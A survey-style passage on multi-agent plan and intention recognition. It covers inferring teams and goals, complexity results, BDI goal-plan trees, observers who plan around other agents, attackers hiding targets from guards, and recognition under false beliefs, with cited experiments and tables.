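*A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) trains a neural network on equilibrium paths computed for agents with known destinations. The network learns to infer each agent's destination from part of its path. Because the training paths include the detours that agents make for one another, the network can learn that a detour may reveal nothing about the destination. However, a game can have several equilibria, so the problem of several equally good plans arises again.

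One agent's plan can also depend on another agent's actions. Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith (2018), in *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, use an example with three depots, where truck drivers move crates and hoist operators load them. The preliminary report of the same title (2017) describes a truck that stands at a depot until 8:07 because a hoist is still loading a crate onto it. The driver seems to be wasting time if judged alone, but the wait is part of a sensible plan when the hoist operator's actions are also considered.

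### Which agent did what, and with whom?

Suppose a listener outside the kitchen hears beans being ground and then oranges being pressed. If Alice is alone and wants one drink, no optimal plan fits both sounds. If Ben is there too, one of them may be making coffee and the other juice, but the listener can't tell who is making which. If they are making both drinks together, either of them could have made either sound.

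The number of ways to divide agents into teams grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents can form teams in 15 ways, counting agents who work alone, and ten agents in 115,975. Watching the agents one at a time may not help because, as *MR-TGN* (2026) points out, a team's intent often emerges from coordinated behaviour and doesn't show in a short stretch of it. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones may be surveying the area together, pursuing separate goals or coordinating an attack.

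Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) formally defined the problem in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*. The record of observed actions is a matrix with one row for each time step and one column for each agent. A team plan from the plan library is a smaller matrix, with one column for each team member. The plan *occurs* in the record if its actions match those in a run of consecutive rows, with a different agent assigned to each of the plan's columns. A hypothesis is a set of occurrences that covers every action in the record exactly once. Each plan has a value, and the recogniser looks for the hypothesis with the highest total value.

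In their example, four agents act for four steps, which gives 16 actions to explain. In one hypothesis that covers all 16, agents 1 and 2 work together on the first step (2 actions) while agent 4 works alone (1 action). Those three then work as a team for the remaining three steps (9 actions). Agent 3 works alone throughout and carries out the same two-step plan twice (4 actions).

This definition allows teams to form and dissolve, but it requires a complete record and doesn't let an agent interleave two plans. According to Albrecht and Stone, Banerjee and Kraemer lifted both restrictions in 2011. The exact cover also prevents an action from serving two plans, although a cook who boils a full kettle may be making both tea and pasta.

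Banerjee and colleagues prove that multi-agent plan recognition is NP-complete, even when the library lists every plan in full and every team has three members. With one agent and the same kind of library, recognition takes only polynomial time, because each plan occupies an interval of time and the recogniser only has to choose intervals that fill the record without overlapping. Single-agent recognition can also be NP-complete, but only when the library is a compact hierarchy that stands for a huge number of plans. With several agents, listing every plan doesn't remove the difficulty, because the recogniser still has to work out which agents belong to the same team.

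The method uses a standard search algorithm for exact covers, modified to abandon a partial hypothesis once its best possible total is too low. On 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps, the savings in search effort tended to grow with the number of solutions. The test measured only search effort, and the records were random, so the results don't show how often the method finds the right teams.

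Grouping agents that behave alike can simplify the problem. Zhang, Zeng and Chen compare each agent's actions with those that typically lead to certain landmarks, then cluster agents with similar results. Landmarks in their work are informative states chosen by someone who knows the domain. But similar behaviour is poor evidence of teamwork. Two people each making coffee may be competing for the only mug, and a truck driver and a hoist operator cooperate by doing different things.

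### Planning for the whole group

As in single-agent recognition, a domain model can replace a plan library. Argenta and Doyle (2016) tested this in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)*, using a blocks domain with different numbers of teams and agents. With the more aggressive of two methods for discarding hypotheses, their program generated 1.05 plans per goal at each time step for teams and 0.56 for a single agent, a modest increase given how many teams are possible.

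Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, compared seven methods and found that only the later version of Argenta and Doyle's program works while the agents are still acting. The other six analyse a finished record, which is too late to help the team.

Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith combine all the agents into one planning problem that a single planner can solve, adding fluents that record which agent may use which object. They encode the observations using the explain and discard actions from *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*. Because agents act at the same time, the planner minimises a plan's *makespan*, the time from the start of its first action to the end of its last, and penalties lengthen the plan instead of raising its cost. Discarding an observation takes ten times as long as the longest action in the domain.

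The table compares three ways of finding the group's goal among four candidates. It gives the number of problems each method solved in four domains, with a limit of 30 minutes. *Delta* uses the 2010 formula, with one matching and one non-matching plan for each goal. In *Diverse*, the planner generates ten different plans for the whole problem and chooses the goals. In *Hybrid*, it generates a few plans for each goal. Unreliable records had missing or false observations.

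| Method | Solved, reliable record | Solved, unreliable record |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 44 of 76 | 414 of 836 |
| Diverse | 48 of 76 | 563 of 836 |
| Hybrid | 67 of 76 | 723 of 836 |

With reliable records, Delta had the highest average rate of ranking the true goal first, but that average covers only the problems it solved. In one domain, where rovers collect samples on a planet, it solved 2 of 19. Hybrid is the safer choice for an observer who needs an answer every time.

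The method can also infer what one member of the group is doing. It finds the group's most probable plan, keeps only the actions of that agent and the agents it interacts with, and treats the effects of these actions as a new record. With reliable observations and the Delta method, the agent's true goal ranked first in 92 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the domain.

The method counts a goal as an agent's own if the agent's actions contribute to it. In the paper's example, Ann is making pasta with a sauce and Bob is making a salad. Bob chops the vegetables used in both the sauce and the salad, so the method counts the sauce among his goals. This is reasonable if he is helping Ann, but if she is only using his leftovers, he contributed to the sauce without intending to.

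### Inferring teams from learned behaviour

Thomas and colleagues train one neural network to use for recognition instead of a planner. The network estimates how likely an agent is to take each action, given its team and that team's goal. A hypothesis divides the agents into teams and assigns each team a goal. Its score is the sum of the log probabilities that the network gives to the observed actions under that hypothesis.

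In their test, four agents formed two teams of two, and each team built a tower from its own seven blocks. There were six ways to assign the agents to the two workspaces and 1,092 possible goals for each team, so the number of hypotheses was

6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784.

Each team's score doesn't depend on the other team's goal, so the program can score each pairing of a team and a goal separately, add the scores, and skip any division into teams whose best total is too low. It had to assemble only 10 complete hypotheses at the last step, and overall it ran 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive search. The speedup is much smaller than the drop in hypotheses because the program still has to score many pairings.

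The recogniser always identified the right teams and goals by the end. It identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but the goals only after 6.4 of 7 steps, or 7.2 of 8.4 when the agents' actions were noisier. Perfect final accuracy is a weak result here, because the observer can see the finished towers by then. The teams were also easy to identify, since no agent ever handled the other team's blocks. These figures come from only five runs at each noise level, and the observer saw everything. Thomas and colleagues suggest testing shared resources and partial observations next.

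Scoring teams separately may work less well when they share resources. The network accounts for the positions of all agents and blocks but not for the other team's goal, so it could misjudge an agent that is waiting because it expects another agent to move.

### Several commitments at once

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention as "choice with commitment" and distinguishes intending from wanting, since people often intend to exercise without wanting to. Its account of commitment follows the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent with an intention looks for a way to achieve it, uses it to decide which other intentions it can adopt, and tracks whether its attempts succeed. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

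This changes what an observer should expect when Alice can't find a mug. She may well have juice if she merely prefers coffee, but if she has committed herself to coffee, she will probably keep looking for one.

The *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) model builds software agents on this idea. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what the agent takes to be true, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues. An agent pursuing an intention has typically selected a plan to carry out.

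*Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) represents intentions with *goal-plan trees*. Each tree has a goal at the top and, below it, the plans that could achieve it. The agent needs only one of these plans. Below each plan are its steps, which the agent has to complete in order. A step is either an action or a subgoal with plans of its own. Alice's tree for coffee would have one branch for ground coffee and one for instant. An intention is a tree plus a marker for the current step.

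A BDI agent can have several intentions and switch between them. In Craft World, the simulated world that Dann and colleagues use, an agent makes sticks at a workbench and planks at a toolshed, and each item requires wood. An agent that wants one of each may collect two pieces of wood before it makes anything. A recogniser that allows only one goal would treat collecting the second piece as wasted effort.

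Training a separate model of behaviour for every combination of goals would soon become impractical, since five possible goals already have 31 combinations. Dann and colleagues train one policy for each goal and measure how badly it predicts the agent's actions. If π_g(a | s) is the probability that the policy for goal g gives to action a in state s, the error at step t is

d_t(g) = −log π_g(a_t | s_t).

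This is what their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes to when the observed action has probability 1. The recogniser then takes a moving average that gives more weight to recent actions:

k_t(g) = 0.95 k_{t−1}(g) + 0.05 d_t(g).

The average starts at 0, which makes early values too low, so the recogniser divides it by 1 − 0.95^t. It then returns every goal whose average is within 2.5 of the lowest. This excludes a goal when its policy gives the recent actions, on average, less than about a twelfth of the probability that the best goal's policy gives them.

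The method can miss goals that the agent is leaving for later. In one run, the other agent's goals were an axe, a bed and a bridge. When it picked up iron, which a bed doesn't need, the recogniser inferred with high confidence that the bed was not a goal. Despite the paper's title, the method infers only the agent's goals, not which plan it has adopted or which step it has reached.

### When is a wrong goal good enough?

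The observer in this work has goals of its own and needs to know what the other agent will do next. Dann and colleagues argue that inferring the wrong goal is acceptable if it leads the observer to choose the same action as the right goal would. For example, leaving the bed out of the inferred goals did no harm as long as the other agent was busy with iron. The observer can use later actions to correct the mistake before it matters.

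The observer plans by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. In the simulations, the other agent pursues whichever inferred goal currently offers it the most reward. It pursues that goal until it succeeds or no longer can, then moves on to the next. Each decision took about 4.5 seconds, of which recognition took less than a millisecond.

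The tests covered ten scenarios in three settings. An agent's score is the number of items it makes. In the *selfish* setting, an agent tries to maximise its own score; in the *allied* setting, the sum of both agents' scores; and in the *adversarial* setting, its own score minus the other agent's. The table compares three planners' results, averaged over four kinds of partner.

| Setting | Ignores the other agent | Infers its goals | Knows its goals |
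|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.62 | 3.69 | 3.98 |
| Allied | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.38 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 1.66 | 1.74 |

Inferring the goals gave about 80 per cent of the benefit of knowing them. In one selfish scenario it did better than knowing them, averaging 4.25 against 3.69. Dann and colleagues think this is because the planner that knows the goals simulates a partner that pursues them all jointly, which not every partner did. Knowing an agent's goals is less useful if the observer is wrong about how the agent will pursue them.

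Another scenario tested the argument about wrong goals. The other agent wanted only sticks, but the recogniser's list of candidates contained only cloth and planks. The average score was 3.26, compared with 2.61 when the observer ignored the other agent and 4.54 when it knew the agent's goal. Planks also need wood, so the wrong goal probably let the observer foresee the competition for wood, but not the trips to the workbench, where the plans differed.

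These tests had only one other agent, and the observer saw all its actions. The recogniser also treats the other agent as unaware of being observed, even in runs where both agents used the same method to predict each other.

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) give the observer's own interests a larger role. They find that no single representation of an opponent's intention suits every task, whereas other methods choose one in advance, such as the opponent's next action or a future state. Their system learns a mixture of representations, one of which captures whatever about the opponent is most informative about the observer's own future rewards. This representation may be ideal for winning a game, but it need not correspond to any goal a person could name, so it would be of little use to someone who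 has to report what the opponent wants.

### Agents that expect to be watched

The agent in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* doesn't notice or react to the observer, but an attacker who knows about a guard will react. Ang and colleagues point out that a shortest path may then no longer be the attacker's best choice, because it can reveal the target early. A very long path is no better, since it gives the guard time to strengthen every target.

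Sometimes an attacker can hide its target without a detour. Suppose a guard on the small grid protects A and B, two equally likely targets. At each step the guard covers one of them, without the attacker seeing which, and gains a point if it is the attacker's target. The attacker also loses a point for each step, so a detour isn't worth taking. An attacker heading for B goes up twice, while one heading for A can start either way.

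If attackers heading for A start by moving right, the first move always reveals the target, and the guard covers it 2.5 times per attack on average. If they start by moving up, the guard can't tell the targets apart until the second move, and the average falls to 2.

After a first move up, the cost-difference formula still gives B a probability of 0.64. For these attackers the probability should be 0.5, because they all move up first.

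Ang and colleagues model such situations as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. The guard's strategy is a set of probabilities for covering each target, depending on where the attacker is. If the guard covers the true target with probability f(s) when the attacker is at s, a step from s costs the attacker

d + q f(s),

where d is the cost of time and q is the penalty when the guard has chosen correctly. The attacker's best reply is the cheapest path under these costs. It is still an optimal plan, but its costs now depend on the observer.

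A linear program finds the guard's best probabilities, and its size grows only polynomially with the map. It covers only strategies that don't depend on how the attacker reached its current location, and it is an open question whether this restriction hurts the guard. The solution is a strategy for the guard and does not rank goals.

The guard can also change the map beforehand. In one example, penalising three of the attacker's moves raised the guard's expected score from 30 to 43.3. A faster method that picked the moves one at a time reached 40. Both figures assume that the attacker plays perfectly, and the experiments included no human attackers.

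*Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) uses a similar game to correct two weaknesses in earlier work on deception. That work typically assumed that the deceiver knows how the observer draws inferences, and it measured success by what the observer believes. But misleading an observer helps an attacker little if it doesn't change what the observer does.

### Goals and mistakes about beliefs

The planning methods above usually give every agent the same, correct view of the world. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its example, Alice buys a cake for Eve's party and goes to the wrong address. Her plan would achieve her goal if her beliefs were true, but the observer knows it will fail. The paper calls such a plan *ill-formed*. If the plan would fail even by Alice's own beliefs, as when she buys the cake and throws it away, it is *incoherent*.

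The observer can use this distinction to decide what to do next. If Alice's plan is ill-formed, the observer can give her the right address. If it looks incoherent, the observer has probably misunderstood what she believes and should ask her.

A goal can also be about someone else's beliefs. If Alice hides the cake in a bag, she may want the cake to be at the party without Eve knowing it. A recogniser that tracks only the cake's location can't distinguish a surprise from an ordinary delivery.

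The method uses the 2010 formula with a planner that tracks what each agent believes, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In one test, Eve needs help and heads for where she wrongly thinks Alice is, and Bob has to infer Eve's destination. When Bob knew about Eve's mistake, he ranked her true destination first in 90 per cent of 20 problems after seeing a tenth of her actions, and in all of them after seeing three tenths. When he assumed that she knew where Alice was, the figures were 10 and 15 per cent.

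This test was favourable because Eve's mistake determined her whole route. It also gave the Bob that succeeded complete knowledge of her beliefs, which a real observer would have to infer as well.

Planning with beliefs can be slow, though the time depends heavily on the planner. In a domain about sharing secrets, one planner's average time rose from 1.7 to 549 seconds when the depth of nested beliefs rose from one to three, while another planner took less than half a second at both depths. In its most general form, however, the planning problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists.

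The table compares the usual form of each task. Few multi-agent methods deal with everything in the right-hand column.

| | Single-agent plan recognition | Multi-agent intention recognition |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | goal, sometimes plan | goals, sometimes teams, plans and beliefs |
| Goals per agent | usually one | often several at once |
| Best plan | depends on the domain and its costs | also depends on the other agents |
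| Observations | all belong to one agent | may need assigning to agents and teams |
| Time | order of actions | actions can overlap |
| Observer | usually an outsider | may be one of the agents |
| Agent's response to the observer | usually none | may help, hide or compete |
| Useful answer | the true goal or plan | sometimes just the next few actions |
| Main difficulty in computing it | plans for each goal | also combinations of teams and goals |
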